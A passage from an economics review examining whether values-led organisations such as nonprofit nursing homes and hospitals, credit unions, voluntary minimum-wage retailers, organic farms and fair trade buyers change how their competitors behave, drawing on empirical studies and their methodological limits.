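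Not all the organisations in these studies are values-led entrants. Some nonprofits were operating long before their commercial rivals, and some of the retailers that raised their minimum pay did so under public pressure. But each did something costly that its competitors did not have to do, and economists measured how those competitors behaved.

### Nursing homes

Families find it hard to judge a nursing home's quality before a relative moves in. In Hirth's (1999) theory, which Horwitz and Nichols (2007) summarise in *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?*, families who cannot judge quality can treat nonprofit status as a sign of it. In this theory, for-profit homes that charge high prices for poor care lose customers to nonprofits and leave the market, which raises the average quality of the remaining for-profit homes.

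Grabowski and Hirth (2003) tested whether nonprofit nursing homes raise quality at competing for-profit homes. Simply comparing towns could mislead, because nonprofits might open where every home would be good anyway. The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on differences in nonprofit share explained by a factor with no other influence on quality. They found that a larger nonprofit share raised quality in for-profit homes and in the market as a whole.

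The weak point is the assumption that the factor has no other influence, which nobody can fully test. Horwitz and Nichols report that Grabowski and Hirth attribute the nonprofit share mainly to history, such as the age of a city, and to how charitable its residents are. But charitable residents may also visit for-profit homes more often and complain about poor care, which could improve those homes even in a town with no nonprofits.

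There is firmer evidence that nonprofit homes had better practices to pass on. Grabowski, Feng and colleagues (2013) studied patients nationwide who entered nursing homes for post-acute care, such as recovery after a hospital stay, in 2004 and early 2005. Their instrument was how much closer each patient lived to a nonprofit home than to a for-profit one, which affects the choice of home but probably not recovery. Patients in nonprofit homes had fewer hospitalisations within 30 days and improved more in mobility, pain and everyday functioning.

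If nonprofits also raise their competitors' standards, the gap between nonprofit and for-profit homes understates the nonprofits' effect, because the for-profit homes are better than they would otherwise have been. If every for-profit home in a market had caught up, the gap would be zero and the nonprofits would appear to make no difference.

For-profit nursing homes can also influence nonprofits. Bowblis, Brunt and Grabowski (2016), in *Competitive Spillovers and Regulatory Exploitation by Skilled Nursing Facilities*, studied the codes that homes use to bill Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans. Nonprofits were less likely than for-profits to put patients in the categories that pay the most. But in markets that for-profits dominated, both kinds of home put more patients in those categories. For-profit homes may be common in places where patients need more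 care, so the higher codes don't prove overbilling.

Grabowski worked on all three studies, and their results are compatible. Families care about quality and can choose another home if they expect poor care. They rarely see the billing codes, and Medicare pays, so a nonprofit that bills modestly wins no customers by doing so and puts no pressure on its competitors.

### Hospitals

Horwitz and Nichols examined which services American urban hospitals offered between 1988 and 2005. They sorted 45 services by profitability, then compared nonprofits in markets where the for-profit share was above 15% with those in markets where it was below 10%.

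Nonprofit hospitals with more for-profit competition were 4.8 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery and 5.8 points more likely to offer MRI scans, both of which are profitable. They were 5.9 points less likely to offer HIV/AIDS treatment and 6 points less likely to offer emergency psychiatric care, which tend to lose money. For-profit hospitals showed no systematic difference, so these results provide no evidence that nonprofits changed what their competitors offered.

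Horwitz and Nichols favour an explanation in which the nonprofits' values stay the same. A nonprofit that wants to treat as many people as possible uses its profitable services to pay for its unprofitable ones. When a for-profit hospital opens nearby and takes many of the profitable patients, the nonprofit has less money to cover its losses and must close some unprofitable services or add profitable ones. Ponthière and Stevens made a similar point about ethical owners who have to break even.

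For-profit hospitals might choose cities where demand for heart surgery is high and few people need psychiatric care. Horwitz and Nichols adjusted for the age, income, education and other characteristics of the local population, but they accept that their results cannot establish cause. They also compared each city with itself over time. Nonprofits again seemed to move toward some profitable services as the for-profit share grew, but almost none of these results were statistically significant. For-profit shares changed little within cities, so this test was unlikely to detect an effect.

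Their best evidence comes from home health care, which was unusually profitable for hospitals from about 1993 to 1997, before Congress cut Medicare payments. During those years, nonprofit hospitals were more likely to offer it if they had many for-profit competitors. After 1998 the difference disappeared. A permanent feature of the cities, such as an older population, would not easily explain a difference that appeared and disappeared with the profits.

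*Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (Duggan, 2000) examines how hospitals responded when California changed Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, in 1990. The change gave large payments to hospitals that treated many poor patients. Nonprofits in areas with many for-profit hospitals responded more strongly than other nonprofits, and Duggan found that differences in their finances did not explain this. The make-up of their governing boards also suggested a stronger interest in profit where the local share of for-profit hospitals was higher.

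In this case, the more profit-minded nonprofits took more low-income patients, but that was not clearly an improvement. *Federal Spending Brings No Extra Care*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Duggan's companion study, reports that for-profits and nonprofits alike attracted the most profitable poor patients, those with Medicaid coverage.

Later research has found the same pattern. Healthcare Dive reported on a study by Horwitz and Nichols in which nonprofit and government hospitals were more likely to behave like for-profits as the for-profit share of their market rose. Duggan has since studied public hospitals that became private. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that these hospitals shed unprofitable Medicaid patients after privatisation and that neighbouring hospitals did too. Duggan attributes this more to necessity than to greed.

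### Credit unions

A credit union takes deposits and makes loans like a bank, but its customers own it. It has no outside shareholders to pay, so it can offer savers higher rates and charge borrowers less. It resembles the entrant in Becchetti and colleagues' model, which sells at cost, but a credit union aims to benefit its own members, not people outside the trade.

Hannan (2002), in *The Impact of Credit Unions on the Rates Offered for Retail Deposits*, tested whether banks pay savers more where credit unions are popular. He used a 1998 survey of about 250 banks and thrifts (savings institutions similar to banks) in some 80 American metropolitan areas. He estimated an equation of the form

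deposit rate = constant + b × credit union presence + effects of other factors,

where b shows how much more a bank pays when credit unions are more common. The other factors included the size of the bank, local wages and office rents, and how far a few banks dominated the area.

Hannan measured credit union presence in three ways, and the number of members per adult gave the clearest results. Membership averaged about 27 per 100 adults. The table shows how much more banks and thrifts paid where membership was one standard deviation higher, or about 13 more members per 100 adults by his figures. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point.

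| Type of account | Average rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Money market account | 2.68% | 11 basis points |
| Interest-paying current account | 1.6% | 11 basis points |
| Three-month certificate of deposit | 4.3% | 9 basis points |

A saver with $10,000 in a money market account would therefore earn about $11 more a year. All nine of Hannan's estimates (three measures for each of three accounts) were positive, but four could easily be due to chance.

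Hannan thinks he probably underestimated the effect. When banks pay well, people have less reason to keep money in a credit union, which makes credit unions look less important in the places where they may have pushed rates up. But his data cover a single year, so he could not track whether rates changed as credit unions grew. If cities with many credit unions also have savers who shop around more, banks there would pay higher rates even if credit unions had no effect.

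Most of the earlier studies that Hannan reviews found effects in the same direction. Tokle and Tokle (2000) studied 122 banks in Idaho and Montana and found higher deposit rates where credit unions held a larger share of deposits, with the clearest results for one- and two-year certificates. Feinberg tracked quarterly bank loan rates from 1992 to 1997 and found that banks charged less for new-car loans where credit unions were stronger. However, Hannan found no significant effect among 412 Pennsylvania banks in 1971, perhaps because credit unions were still too small in most of those markets for banks to notice.

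A 2017 rule change gave economists a better test. Credit unions may serve only people with something in common, such as an employer or a place of residence. That year the federal regulator relaxed this requirement for federally chartered credit unions but not for state-chartered ones. Competition suddenly increased for banks in areas that already had many federal credit unions, but changed little for banks elsewhere. *Credit Union Expansions* (Chen, Ramcharan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups of banks before and after the change.

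Small banks raised their deposit rates, cut their loan rates and lent more to people who had struggled to get credit. Small banks and credit unions both approved a larger share of mortgage applications from low-income borrowers. Large banks, however, did not raise their deposit rates to keep customers. They shifted toward standardised mortgages that require less knowledge of the borrower, and they were more likely to close branches in areas where federal credit unions were strong.

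Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the cost of local knowledge. A small bank knows its area and can afford to compete for customers there, while a large bank would have to spend more to do so and has business elsewhere. Large banks were already closing branches for other reasons, including mergers and new technology, so credit unions probably sped up the closures.

These responses help savers and borrowers, but they are not evidence of a new norm. A small bank that raises its deposit rate to compete with a nearby credit union can lower it again if the credit union closes.

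### Minimum pay at large retailers

Since 2014 several of the largest American employers have promised all their staff a minimum wage above the legal one. Walmart set a minimum of $9 an hour and later raised it, and Amazon moved to $15 in 2018. If workers then left other employers for these companies, the other employers would have to pay more to keep their remaining staff.

In *Spillover Effects from Voluntary Employer Minimum Wages* (2021), Derenoncourt, Noelke and colleagues reported that other employers raised pay after Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Costco raised their minimum wages. They used employee surveys and millions of online job advertisements. Other employers with low-wage jobs seemed most often to match the large retailer's new wage exactly.

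The researchers later discovered that their method alone had produced this result. They had few wage observations for each employer, and they used these to decide which employers paid far less than the new minimum. Suppose two employers both pay $12 on average but advertise individual jobs at $11 to $13. Before Amazon's announcement, the researchers happen to see an $11 advertisement from the first employer and a $13 one from the second. Later advertisements from both average $12. Although neither employer has changed its pay, the first seems to have raised it by a dollar and the second to have cut it by a dollar, so the one that had looked further below Amazon's $15 appears to have responded.

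Statisticians call this mean reversion. An unusually low observation tends to precede a more normal one, whatever happens in between. Researchers can check for it with a placebo test, in which they pretend the announcement came earlier. If wages still seem to respond, the announcement cannot be the cause. After Derenoncourt and colleagues ran such tests and revised their estimates, they no longer found evidence of spillovers. They published a notice saying so and started again with better data.

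For the new study, Derenoncourt and Weil (2024), in *Voluntary Minimum Wages*, used payroll records for about 18 million hourly workers, which show what employers really paid. They examined 20 increases in minimum pay at five retailers with more than 150,000 employees each. For each area, they calculated how much the retailer's wage bill had to rise to bring everyone up to the new minimum:

gap = (sum of the raises needed) ÷ (sum of current hourly wages).

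A shop that pays one worker $12 an hour and another $16 would have to raise the first worker's wage by $3 to meet a $15 minimum. Its gap, the required raise divided by the shop's total hourly wages, would be 3/28, or about 11%, which was also the average for the $15 minimums in the study. If the policy affected other employers, their wages should have risen more in areas where the retailer's gap was large.

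The retailers' own wages rose by about 10% after the $15 minimums, and their worker turnover fell by about 15%. Other employers' wages barely moved over the next six months. Derenoncourt and Weil looked at all other employers in the area, then at industries that often exchanged workers with the retailer, and finally at individual employers that had exchanged workers with it in the previous year. Even in this last group, they could rule out a spillover larger than 0.2%. The final version, *Voluntary Minimum Wages* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2025), adds records from a payroll company and describes the spillovers as "small, often economically negligible".

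Other employers had little need to respond because the retailers did not take many more of their workers. The retailers grew mainly by keeping existing staff and, if anything, hired fewer new people. Other employers found it harder to recruit from the retailers but hired elsewhere without raising pay.

The study compares one area with another, so it cannot show whether the announcements changed pay across the whole country. It would miss, for example, a chain that followed Amazon by raising its pay everywhere. Derenoncourt and Weil warn against concluding that voluntary minimums did not spread nationally. Companies made 23 such announcements in 2021 alone, which the researchers liken to an arms race for workers. But some of these companies may have been responding to the labour shortage or to Fight for $15, a union-led campaign that began in 2012, rather than to one another.

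### Nurses' pay

Hospitals responded differently when a competitor raised nurses' pay. Until 1991, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former soldiers, paid its nurses on a national scale. In San Francisco, a new nurse earned $14.00 an hour at a VA hospital and an average of $16.30 elsewhere. A new law then tied VA pay to local wages, and about two-thirds of VA hospitals raised nurses' pay immediately.

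Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs (2010), in *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?*, used this law to study how competing hospitals set wages. In their model, hospitals stand around a circle and nurses dislike travelling, so each hospital competes mainly with its nearest neighbours. A competing hospital then pays

w = (1 − v)w* + v × (the VA wage),

where w* is the wage that hospitals would choose if none had its pay fixed by law. The weight v lies between 0 and one half. It is smaller for hospitals further from the VA hospital and in markets with more hospitals, so a competitor should follow a VA pay rise only in part.

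Other hospitals changed their wages in response to changes in VA pay, and those within 15 miles of a VA hospital responded most strongly. According to Derenoncourt and Weil, a 10% rise in VA pay raised pay at neighbouring hospitals by about 1.9%.

One weakness is that the size of each VA pay rise depended on what nearby hospitals already paid. If wages were growing faster in expensive cities such as San Francisco for other reasons, some of that growth would look like a response to the VA. The VA was also catching up with its competitors, whereas a values-led entrant would try to pay more than they did.

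Derenoncourt and Weil suggest two reasons why raises spread to competing employers in nursing but not in retail. The first is that large retailers raised pay mainly to keep existing staff, whereas the VA hospitals that Staiger and colleagues describe had many vacancies and received extra money to fill them. The second is that a hospital replacing a nurse has fewer people to choose from than a shop replacing a cashier.

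### Organic fields and their neighbours

Farmers can affect one another without competing for customers or staff. *Spillover effects of organic agriculture on pesticide use on nearby fields*, by Larsen, Noack and Powers, covers about 14,000 fields a year in Kern County, California, from 2013 to 2019. It relates pesticide use on each field to the amount of organic land within 2.5 kilometres, adjusting for the crop, farmer, area and year.

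With 10% more organic land nearby, farmers used 0.3% more pesticide on conventional fields and 3% less on organic ones. Most of the difference came from insecticides. The likely reason is that organic fields have more insect pests but also more of the spiders, birds and beetles that eat them. When pests spread to a conventional field, the farmer sprays more, which may kill the predators too. On organic fields, the predators can survive and eat some of the pests, so farmers need less pesticide.

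The researchers inferred this explanation from where and when farmers sprayed, because they did not count insects. But conventional farmers started using more pesticide only after neighbouring fields became organic, which makes it less likely that something else about the area caused the increase.

In the researchers' simulation, a small amount of organic land scattered across the county raises total insecticide use, because spraying increases more on conventional fields than it falls on organic ones. Grouping the organic fields together prevents this. If organic farming covered 20% of the cropland, up from about 5.5% in 2019, insecticide use would fall by about 10% with the organic fields grouped together and about half that with the fields scattered.

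All of this can happen without anyone's standards changing. Conventional farmers might also learn from organic neighbours that they can spray less, but if so, the effect in Kern County was too weak to outweigh that of the extra pests. Someone who looked only at total pesticide use could mistake the effect of insects moving between fields for a change in farmers' opinions of organic methods.

### Why some competitors responded

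In most of the studies that found a response, competitors risked losing customers or staff who were hard to replace. Small banks depended on local savers, and hospitals near a VA hospital could not easily find other nurses. Employers near a large retailer, however, could still fill their jobs at the old wage, and most did not raise it.

This may also explain why nonprofit hospitals moved toward their for-profit competitors rather than the reverse. Nonprofits lose income when a for-profit attracts heart patients, but a for-profit has no reason to change when a nonprofit treats psychiatric emergencies, because it did not want those patients. The nonprofit's care may even make it easier for the for-profit to turn them away. Horwitz and Nichols cite research by Clement and colleagues (2002), who found that for-profits provided less charity care as nonprofits provided more, much as Martin's model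 of ethical and ordinary firms predicts.

The large effect on retail pay almost disappeared when it was studied with better methods, and the effects in the nursing home and early credit union studies might do the same with equally detailed data. But the 2017 rule change gave Chen and colleagues a much stronger test than Hannan had, and they still found that small banks improved their rates.

Large companies are the hardest to influence through local competition. Hannan notes that banks with branches in many cities tend to offer the same rates in all of them, so a popular credit union in one city gives such a bank little reason to change its rates. An ethical competitor would have to threaten a large company's business in many places at once, or influence it in some way other than by taking its customers and staff.

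## Organic food

Large companies can also start selling an ethical product themselves. Small farms and health-food shops developed organic food over several decades. The United States government then gave it a legal definition, and large growers and supermarkets came to handle much of the trade. Any farmer could adopt the legal standard without sharing the organic movement's ideals, and critics argue that organic farming lost much of its original meaning as a result.

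### From a movement to a legal standard

Early American organic farmers used natural materials instead of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, kept livestock as part of the farm and rotated several crops. Sikavica and Pozner (2013) report in *Paradise Sold* that these farmers sold mostly to customers directly in the 1940s and through small health-food shops from the 1950s to the 1980s. They opposed industrial agriculture but never agreed on exactly what organic farming was.

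In 1973 a group of farmers founded California Certified Organic Farmers to set uniform standards and check that its members met them. By the mid-1990s it had five competitors in the state. Buck, Getz and Guthman point out in *Consolidating the Commodity Chain* (1996) that all six certifiers relied largely on fees from their members, so they might gain more by protecting growers than by enforcing the rules. The same incentive appears in Martin's model of competing labels.

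Demand for organic food rose sharply in 1989 after a scare over Alar, a chemical used on apples, and this helped quadruple California's certified organic land. Congress passed the Organic Foods Production Act the next year, but the national rules took effect only in 2002. One dispute was over whether certifiers could still require more than the federal standard. Some feared that officials in Washington would give in to agribusiness and weaken the standard. One certifier wanted to "take the religion out of certification" and make it as routine as getting a driving licence. According to Buck and colleagues, many large corporations were waiting for a single national market before investing heavily.

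Sikavica and Pozner give government figures for certified land, from which the average size of an operation follows.

| Year | Certified acres | Certified operations | Acres per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 935,450 | 3,587 | 261 |
| 2002 | 1,925,534 | 7,323 | 263 |
| 2008 | 4,815,959 | 12,941 | 372 |

The average hardly changed in the decade before the national rules and then rose by about 40%, although it varied a good deal from year to year. Even after this growth, certified land made up only 0.57% of American farmland in 2008.

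Organic food has become more established in parts of Europe. German sales rose from 2.1 billion euros in 2000 to 15 billion in 2020. *How to influence the trajectory of organic agriculture's development* (Chance, Le Velly and Goulet, 2018) reports that organic products had 30% of the French retail market for eggs and 12% for milk by 2017. Supermarkets sell much of this food, with 90% of organic sales in Denmark and about 45% in France, according to *Values and Volume in Sustainable Organic Market Chains* (Lamine and Noe, 2017).

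### The conventionalisation thesis

In late 1995 Buck and colleagues interviewed about 70 people who grew, packed, sold or regulated organic vegetables in northern California. One small farm grew more than 30 kinds of greens. A large company grew only carrots. It farmed 45,000 acres, 1,500 of them organically, and moved its organic crop from the desert in winter to higher ground in summer. Once large growers had mechanised the production of baby salad greens, many small farms could no longer grow them at a profit.

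The researchers also found that work once done on the farm, such as making compost and washing and packing vegetables, was moving to outside companies. These companies earned much of the profit, while growers on contract carried the risk of a bad harvest. Their article, *From Farm to Table* (Buck et al., 1997), argues that agribusiness was entering the most valuable parts of the organic trade and that growing and marketing in those parts increasingly resembled conventional agriculture. This argument became known as the conventionalisation thesis.

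Guthman developed the explanation in her book *Agrarian Dreams*. UC Santa Cruz's *First major study of organic farming in California yields surprises* (2004) reports her argument that Californian land prices reflect the value of the crops the land can produce. Suppose a farmer can earn $3,000 an acre before rent by growing organic salad all year, or $2,000 by resting the soil under cover crops for part of the year. If salad growers bid the rent up to $2,500, the farmer who rests the soil loses $500 an acre. A higher price for organic food does not solve the problem, because it also raises the rent salad growers can afford.

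The rules made intensive farming easier because they dealt mainly with materials. A grower could replace a synthetic fertiliser with a permitted one and change little else. Buck and colleagues ask whether a fertiliser made in California from Norwegian kelp, Texan bat guano, bone meal from Iowa and potash from Utah is sustainable, given the fuel needed to bring them together. Growers who made such substitutions could sell under the same label as those who had redesigned their farms. As more growers entered and the organic premium shrank, they all came under pressure to compete on price, much as Shleifer's model predicts.

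Guthman found that most of the growth in organic farming came from conventional growers who converted, did well and recruited others. She rejects the popular belief that big corporations took it over. Companies such as Earthbound Farm brought in experienced conventional growers because they wanted more professionalism than the organic pioneers had offered. These growers kept their marketing contacts and labour practices.

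The thesis is based on California, which is unusual. Small family farms were never the norm there, as Guthman herself says, and the state's farmers specialise in expensive crops that they can grow all year. Buck and colleagues also reported that most organic food still reached customers in ways that ran against conventional trends.

### What researchers found elsewhere

Researchers in other countries have compared organic farms with conventional ones, and recent converts to organic farming with its pioneers. Some found that organic farms in New Zealand and Australia, like those in California, had split into large commercial farms and small ones that kept the original practices and sold locally. Studies in Ontario, West Germany and Austria did not support this finding. Chance and colleagues conclude from the research as a whole that neither conventionalisation nor a split is inevitable.

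In *Are the motives of recent adopters in line with the conventionalisation hypothesis?*, Best (2006) found that new organic farmers in Germany cared less than conventional farmers about high yields and market prices, and more about avoiding chemicals and receiving subsidies. This is evidence against the idea that organic farming attracts people who care only about profit. The findings concern only motives, and farmers with good motives still have to cover their costs.

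Lamine and Noe draw on case studies of 19 organic supply chains from a project covering 11 European countries. Members of the successful chains kept discussing what their values meant as the chains grew, coordinated the different timescales on which farmers and buyers plan, and brought in a wider range of skills. The project's researchers chose chains that had grown and whose values went beyond the organic rules, so the cases can show how some businesses avoid conventionalisation but not how many do.

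### Organic Valley

Organic Valley, an American cooperative owned by farmers, had annual sales of about $1 billion when *Social Enterprise as Collective Action* examined it. It aims to pay organic family farms a high, stable price for their milk and other produce, and puts this ahead of profit. That leaves it at a disadvantage against dairies that can pay farmers less.

Several groups help Organic Valley cover the cost. Customers pay a premium, investors supply capital partly for social reasons, skilled employees accept less than the market rate, and farmers commit themselves to the cooperative. In the model by Becchetti and colleagues, only customers pay for the entrant's higher standard. An ordinary dairy would probably find Organic Valley's broader support hard to copy, since its staff and shareholders have less reason to make sacrifices for its suppliers.

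The cooperative has also enlarged the organic market by persuading conventional farmers to convert and shops to stock organic products. The paper presents Organic Valley as an exception to theories that expect such businesses to stay small. The case is good evidence that a values-led firm can grow large while keeping a costly commitment to its suppliers. However, the paper deals with prices and organisation, and does not compare how members treat their soil or animals with how other organic farms treat theirs.

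### Who weakened the standard?

Conventional companies could enter the organic market by converting some of their land, adding an organic product line or buying an organic business. Buck and colleagues saw agribusiness firms experimenting with all three. Lamine and Noe, citing Howard (2009), describe companies in the American organic industry buying competitors and expanding into related products. A food company that buys an organic brand need not change its other products, but it gains a commercial interest in how the organic rules develop.

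Sikavica and Pozner describe a long struggle over the rules for organic food between "agrarians", who wanted an alternative to industrial farming, and "expansionists", who wanted a larger market. The expansionists had more money and better connections. Sikavica and Pozner quote the writer Michael Pollan, who thought "Big Organic" had won every argument.

Guthman, however, blames the pioneering growers who wrote the early standards for concentrating on materials and neglecting farmworkers' wages and conditions. These growers also had a financial reason to keep the label scarce, because fewer competitors meant a higher premium. Horton, reviewing Guthman's book, describes how the purpose of the rules shifted from spreading a way of farming to protecting a brand, and then to defining the word "organic".

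A later dispute concerned hydroponic farms, which grow plants without soil. In 2017 the National Organic Standards Board, which advises the government on organic rules, voted eight to seven against a proposal to bar them from certification. Older organic growers were furious. But the Breakthrough Institute's *Strawberry Fields Forever?* notes that the rules had long allowed such methods, so the board was declining to tighten the standard, not loosening it. This fits Hockerts and Wüstenhagen's prediction that established companies will want to keep a standard fixed while pioneers try to raise it.

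### The missing limit on size

Sikavica and Pozner ask why small organic farms lost their separate market when small breweries and radio stations in the United States kept theirs. Movements opposed to mass production supported all three. But the Brewers Association defined a microbrewery as one producing no more than 15,000 barrels, and regulations limited a micro-radio station to a range of about 3.5 miles, so large companies could not qualify. Beer enthusiasts also told one another when a supposed craft beer came from a mass brewer.

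Organic farming had no such limit, and its definition was vague from the start. A large grower could therefore meet the rules and call itself organic, and few shoppers knew enough to object. By 2005 only about a third of people who bought organic food were committed to it. Some small farmers have since given up certification, which they regard as expensive and too weak to mean much. They sell instead to local customers who know how they farm.

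A size limit would probably have protected the pioneers' identity, but it would also have kept organic methods off large farms. Sikavica and Pozner accept that organic vegetables still reduce the use of synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, even when they are grown as a single crop and sold in supermarkets.

The Danish and Japanese organic movements took opposite sides of this trade-off. Fomsgaard's *Institutionalisation of Social Movements* compares Denmark's main organic association, which worked closely with the state, with its Japanese counterpart, which long opposed state involvement. Danish organic farming grew remarkably and survived a change of government, but power in the association passed from the pioneers to converted farmers, and the association stopped raising hard questions about industrial agriculture. Japan's movement did little to expand the organic sector, but it influenced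 official language, and phrases such as "produce locally, eat locally" increasingly appeared in policy documents. Denmark also had a more sympathetic government from the beginning, so strategy alone does not explain the difference in growth.

### The German pioneers

The best case that individual firms influence their industry comes from Germany. Stöhr and Herzig (2022) interviewed the heads of four organic food and drink companies there for *Organic pioneers and the sustainability transformation of the German food market*. Each company had 130 to 250 employees and roughly four decades of experience.

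These companies built up their own suppliers. One drinks company employed an agricultural engineer to advise farmers, and another supported an association of small orchards even though their quantities of fruit were too small to be profitable. When organic food entered ordinary shops in the late 1990s, one company created a second brand for those shops and kept its original brand for the specialist shops that had helped to establish it. Another produced organic goods for retailers' own labels, an arrangement similar to the one between Tony's and Albert Heijn.

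One of the drinks companies also announced a stricter production method at a national press conference and tried to make it compulsory for every producer. The law did not change, but other organic producers now use the method. Stöhr and Herzig do not report that conventional producers adopted it.

To resist mission drift, the founders turned down investors whose aims they distrusted, and several decided to transfer their companies to foundations whose statutes would protect their values. Stöhr and Herzig conclude that these choices, rather than any weakness in established companies, explain why the pioneers grew for so long almost undisturbed. Four interviews don't support so strong a conclusion. The founders were describing their own success, and large companies may have ignored the early organic market because it was too small, as Hockerts and Wüstenhagen suggest.

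### Changes on conventional farms and in supermarkets

A conventional farmer who converts a field to organic changes how it is farmed, so the conversion is substantive imitation even if the motive is profit. Large growers often imitated on a small scale. About 3% of the carrot company's land was organic. A large lettuce company bought two tracts of certified land instead of converting its own, so it entered the organic market without giving up chemicals on any field it already farmed.

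Some farmers converted to organic farming for reasons other than competition from organic producers. During the farm crisis of the 1980s, some stopped using pesticides to save money and only then discovered that they could charge more for the crop. Others told Guthman that they had converted because they feared a ban on the pesticides they relied on, or worried about the health risks. The organic market gave these farmers a way to profit from using fewer chemicals, but much of the pressure to do so had come from campaigners and regulators. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* had made pesticides a national concern in 1962, long before supermarkets sold much organic food.

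Organic firms' effect on land that stays conventional is harder to find. In Kern County, farmers used slightly more pesticide on conventional fields when there was more organic land nearby. To test for influence through the market, researchers could compare crops under the same pesticide laws and check whether conventional growers cut spraying more on the crops where they had lost more customers to organic produce. A fall in spraying across every crop would point to regulation or better technology instead.

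The evidence that supermarkets changed what they sell is clearer than the evidence that their non-organic suppliers changed how they farm. Many American chains dropped their organic lines after the first surge of interest in the late 1980s, but by 2000 conventional shops sold more organic food than natural-food shops did. The French market shares for organic eggs and milk are large enough to matter to any supermarket, but they do not show how farmers kept the hens that laid the other 70% of the eggs. Hörisch's 2018 study of the German egg industry, which Stöhr and Herzig summarise, found that small sustainable producers could influence large ones as their market grew. The study relied mainly on published material and market observations, with two short interviews.

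### How much of this was drift?

The organic sector can become more conventional even if no pioneer changes its practices. Suppose ten pioneer farms score 9 out of 10 for environmental practice and ten conventional farms score 2. If the conventional farms convert to organic and improve to 5, the average organic score falls from 9 to 7, which looks like a decline in standards, but the average across all 20 farms rises from 5.5 to 7. If price competition then drives the pioneers down to 6, the overall average returns to 5.5.

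The evidence supports the first part of this example more than the second. Guthman's finding that conventional growers converted in large numbers fits the first part, and researchers have documented these growers' arrival in some detail. The pressure of land prices and a shrinking premium fits the second part, but many pioneers kept their practices, moved to other crops or left certification altogether. The standards behind the organic label changed more than the practices of many of the people who created it. Conventional growers did imitate the pioneers on the fields they converted, but in the United States those fields were so few that organic farming remained far from an industry norm.

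## Fair trade

Fair trade rules deal with what buyers pay and whom they buy from, unlike the organic rules, which dealt mainly with what farmers put on their fields. A large company therefore cannot meet fair trade rules just by replacing one material with another. Many of the largest food companies joined the scheme anyway, and several later left it for programmes of their own.

### How the scheme works

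A company that wants the Fairtrade mark on its coffee must buy the beans from a democratic cooperative of small farmers. According to *Mainstreaming Fair Trade Coffee* (Raynolds, 2009), the company at that time also had to pay at least $1.25 a pound for arabica beans, plus 10 cents for community projects and another 20 cents if the coffee was organic. It had to sign a long-term contract and, if the cooperative asked, pay up to 60% of the price before delivery.

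When the market price is above the minimum, the company pays the market price instead:

payment = the higher of (minimum price, market price) + premium.

On these terms, a cooperative selling ordinary coffee would receive $1.35 a pound when the market price was 80 cents, and $1.70 when it was $1.60. The scheme adds 55 cents in the first case but only 10 in the second, so it helps farmers most when prices are low.

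How much Fairtrade's minimum price helps cocoa farmers depends on how high it is set. Barston (2026) reports that cocoa fell from nearly $13,000 a tonne to under $3,000 by March 2026. Fairtrade's *Cocoa FMP Differential Announcement* (2025) gives a minimum of $3,500 and a premium of $240 for most countries, which guaranteed their cooperatives at least $3,740. But for Ghana, Fairtrade's *Cocoa Price Announcement* (2025) lists a minimum of only $2,400, which would have made no difference at a market price of $2,900. Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire grow about two-thirds of the world's cocoa. Fairtrade America announced that the minimum would rise to $3,500 in Ghana and €3,200 in Côte d'Ivoire in October 2026, after the market price had collapsed.

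### From charity shops to supermarkets

After the Second World War, church and development groups began paying poor producers favourable prices for handicrafts and selling the goods to supporters. "World shops" spread across Europe in the 1960s and 1970s and also taught their customers about trade policy. This branch of the movement stayed small, with sales of about $193 million a year when Raynolds wrote.

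In the late 1980s campaigners created a label for any company that met the terms, so fair trade food could be sold in ordinary supermarkets. Sales of labelled products grew from less than $1 billion in 2001 to more than $7 billion about a decade later (Jaffee and Howard, 2016, *Who's the Fairest of Them All?*). In Britain and Ireland, Cadbury Dairy Milk carried the mark from 2009 and the four-finger Kit Kat from 2010.

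Early values-led entrants helped create fair trade labels, which gave their rivals a ready-made standard, and showed that shoppers would buy fair trade products. Equal Exchange, an American workers' cooperative founded in 1986, helped launch the US label and was the first company to use it. Cafédirect, founded by British charities in 1991, helped establish the Fairtrade Foundation, which runs the label in Britain, and became the country's fourth-largest coffee company.

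But Starbucks agreed to sell fair trade coffee in 2000 only after activists pressured it, so the entrants deserve only part of the credit. The existing label and suppliers made it easier for activists to make a precise demand, but the label might have reached few large companies if nobody had campaigned outside their shops.

### Three kinds of buyer

The companies that used the label behaved very differently from one another. Raynolds interviewed representatives of dozens of importers and roasters, as well as farmers and leaders at four cooperatives in Mexico and Peru. She divided the buyers into three groups, though she regards them as points on a continuum.

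Mission-driven companies, such as Equal Exchange and Cafédirect, sell only fair trade products and often do more than the rules require. Cafédirect gives its growers shares and seats on the board, and spends over 90% of its profits supporting them. Quality-driven companies sell gourmet coffee and have found that paying in advance and dealing directly with growers help secure good beans. Market-driven companies, such as Starbucks, Nestlé and the supermarket chain Tesco, buy a small part of their coffee on fair trade terms and the rest as before.

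The table combines what Raynolds learned from the buyers with what the cooperatives told her.

| | Mission-driven | Quality-driven | Market-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share bought on fair trade terms | All | Large | Small |
| Price | Often above the minimum | Often above the minimum, for better beans | Rarely above the minimum |
| Advance payment | Always | Always | Often refused |
| Length of relationship | Years, often decades | Less durable | One-year contracts, with no assurance of renewal |

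Every buyer paid the minimum price, which auditors could check from the invoices. The rules also entitled cooperatives to ask for credit, but some market-driven buyers refused to deal with those that did. A cooperative that needed the sale would not ask, and the buyer's paperwork would look correct. By the definitions used here, these buyers imitated the price substantively and much of the rest symbolically.

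### How large buyers weakened the standard

A company that dislikes an ethical standard can attack it in public, set up a rival one, or join the scheme and press for easier terms. The sociologist Daniel Jaffee argues in *Weak Coffee* (2012) that large companies took the third course with fair trade. Certifiers wanted the growth that large companies could provide, so they changed the rules to bring the companies in.

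The clearest example is the minimum purchase rule, which at first required American companies to buy at least 5% of their coffee on fair trade terms before they could use the label. The certifier, then called Transfair USA, had dropped this rule by the time Starbucks joined with less than 1%. Smaller companies complained that Starbucks was getting the reputation without the cost. By 2007, however, fair trade coffee made up 6% of what Starbucks bought, more than the old rule required, though the company expected the share to fall. Dropping the rule may therefore have increased the amount of coffee bought on fair trade terms.

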